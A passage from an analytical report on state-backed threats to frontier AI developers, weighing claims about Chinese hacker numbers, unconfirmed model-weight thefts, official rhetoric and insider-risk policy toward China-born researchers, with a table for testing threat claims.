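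The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets one country's attackers against the investigators of a single American agency and leaves out the NSA, Cyber Command and every company's security staff. Wray was asking for money at the time. *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'* (Warminsky) reports that the FBI wanted 192 more cyber positions. Added to a staff of 1,000, they would have changed the ratio from 50 to 1 to about 42 to 1.

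Other figures have become exaggerated as people repeated them. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima gives one European agency's estimate that all of China's intelligence and security operations might employ up to 600,000 people. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Journal, reported that as many as 600,000 may be "working on cyber operations".

Lin (2026) told the same commission as Lohn that the ratio shows Beijing can run many campaigns at once, and that this matters more than the exact figure. That is largely right for a developer's planning. Vanderlee (2022) found that Chinese groups vary in skill, so this estimate assumes that only a tenth of the hackers could work on an OC4 operation. A total of 175,000 hackers would then supply 175 teams of 100 at the same time, 50,000 would supply 50, and Paller's lower guess would supply 15. A developer should plan for an OC4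 operation in all three cases. The totals don't show how many of those teams would choose an AI company.

### What the missing theft shows

As of December 2025, when the International AI Safety Report looked for thefts of any kind, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a closed frontier model's weights. The 2026 break-ins at Mercor, Mistral, OpenAI and Fireworks AI exposed code, credentials or customers' data, but none of those companies has confirmed losing a closed model. The nearest thing to a reported attempt at such a theft is Google's finding that a China-linked group has targeted proprietary AI research in North America, which Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

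This is reassuring only to the extent that such thefts become public. The 18% ceiling on each developer's yearly risk assumed that they all do. If only one in five did, the same absence of known thefts would be consistent with a yearly risk of up to 90%.

Skilled intruders are hard to detect, and there are other good reasons to think that many intrusions stay hidden. RAND gives examples of states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. It adds that some senior security experts don't know about certain tools or think them impossible. Even cheap equipment can surprise people. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Lee describes a contractor group that operated from May 2018 to June 2026, with clients including China's Ministry of State Security and army. The US Justice Department did not seize the group's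 web domains until August 2026.

Lee also expects the record to become less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on hackers who misuse their models, but the companies behind Chinese models don't. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models. If so, American developers' reports could show less Chinese hacking while the total rises. TeamT5 sells threat intelligence, so its figure warrants the same caution as CrowdStrike's.

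Some evidence against theft doesn't depend on detecting an intrusion. Chinese companies allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to distil American models, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. This is only weak evidence about what an intelligence service might hold and not share.

### How Beijing describes American models

Chinese officials describe American AI in similar terms. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. The first was to China's political security, because "hostile forces" could use AI to cheaply produce rumours and stir up confrontation. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangers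 China's critical infrastructure.

Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China, and didn't mention China's own hacking. The article criticised export controls and closed models, and presented AI as a global public good, a position that suits a country whose companies release open models. As a minister who runs a spy service, Chen has as much to gain from alarm as an FBI director does.

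The fear still has a basis. American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the Five Eyes governments had given a similar warning about AI in June 2026. Martin adds that reports of software flaws have reached record levels since June, but attacks have not risen in proportion. So far, that is evidence against the more urgent versions of both warnings.

### Researchers born in China

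Suspicion of China also falls on people with ties to the country. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. It began as a campaign against economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties from American funders. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the next month, conceding that it had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

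Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in 2023 in which 72% of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States. An advocacy group ran the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. There is mistrust on the Chinese side too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

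Birthplace is a poor way for a developer to identify insider threats. Suppose 300 of the example developer's researchers were born in China and one of them is passing secrets to Beijing. Suspecting all 300 would mean suspecting 299 innocent people, and the same approach would have missed Peter Williams, the Australian who sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker. Requiring a second person to approve any copying of weights guards against both kinds of insider.

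The Chinese state may pressure researchers through relatives in China, and a developer should plan for that. But a researcher who expects to be treated as a suspect has good reason not to report the first threatening phone call. A confidential contact who can offer help would probably protect the company better than extra questioning.

### Testing a threat claim

Most claims about attackers can be assessed by asking four questions: what the source gains if people believe the claim, whether it concerns ability or an actual attempt, which tier of operation it describes, and what evidence would count against it. The table applies these questions to the sceptics' claims as well.

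| Claim | Source's interest | Ability or attempt | Tier named | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has over 175,000 hackers (RAND, from Wray) | The FBI wanted a larger budget | Ability | None | An FBI headcount with a definition of "hacker" |
| China is behind 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology firms (CrowdStrike) | It sells protection | Attempts, on a sector much wider than AI | None | Counts by others who watch different networks |
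| Most major state attacks stay secret (RAND's experts) | Many work in national security | Attempts | Roughly OC4 and OC5 | Declassified files with few unknown cases |
| American models endanger China (Chen) | The ministry gains from alarm | Ability | None | Years without such attacks |
| The AI race is largely a fiction (Transformer) | It wants more cooperation and regulation | Neither; it concerns China's aims | None | Beijing pooling its computing power to build general AI |

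News coverage can change a claim, as it did with CrowdStrike's. The Washington Times (2026) opened its report by saying that Chinese hackers were increasing attacks aimed at stealing advanced American AI, but CrowdStrike's published summary named no AI developer among the victims.

When a source stands to gain from a claim, the claim is weaker evidence, though not necessarily false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is serious. If a security firm would announce the threat 90% of the time when it was serious and 60% of the time when it wasn't, an announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. A warning from a reviewer with nothing to sell, who would give one in 80% of serious cases and 10% of others, should raise it from 50% to about 89%. Statements against a source's interest deserve more weight for the same reason. For example, Google sells threat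 intelligence, but it reported that the number of zero-days it linked to Chinese state groups fell from 12 in 2023 to five in 2024.

Evidence against the threat is hardest to specify for the top tiers, because secrecy could explain any absence of known attacks. A developer can still decide in advance what would change its estimate. For example, it might agree to lower its estimate of OC4 activity if, over two years, its staff caught most of the testers who imitated a patient intruder and found no real intruder.
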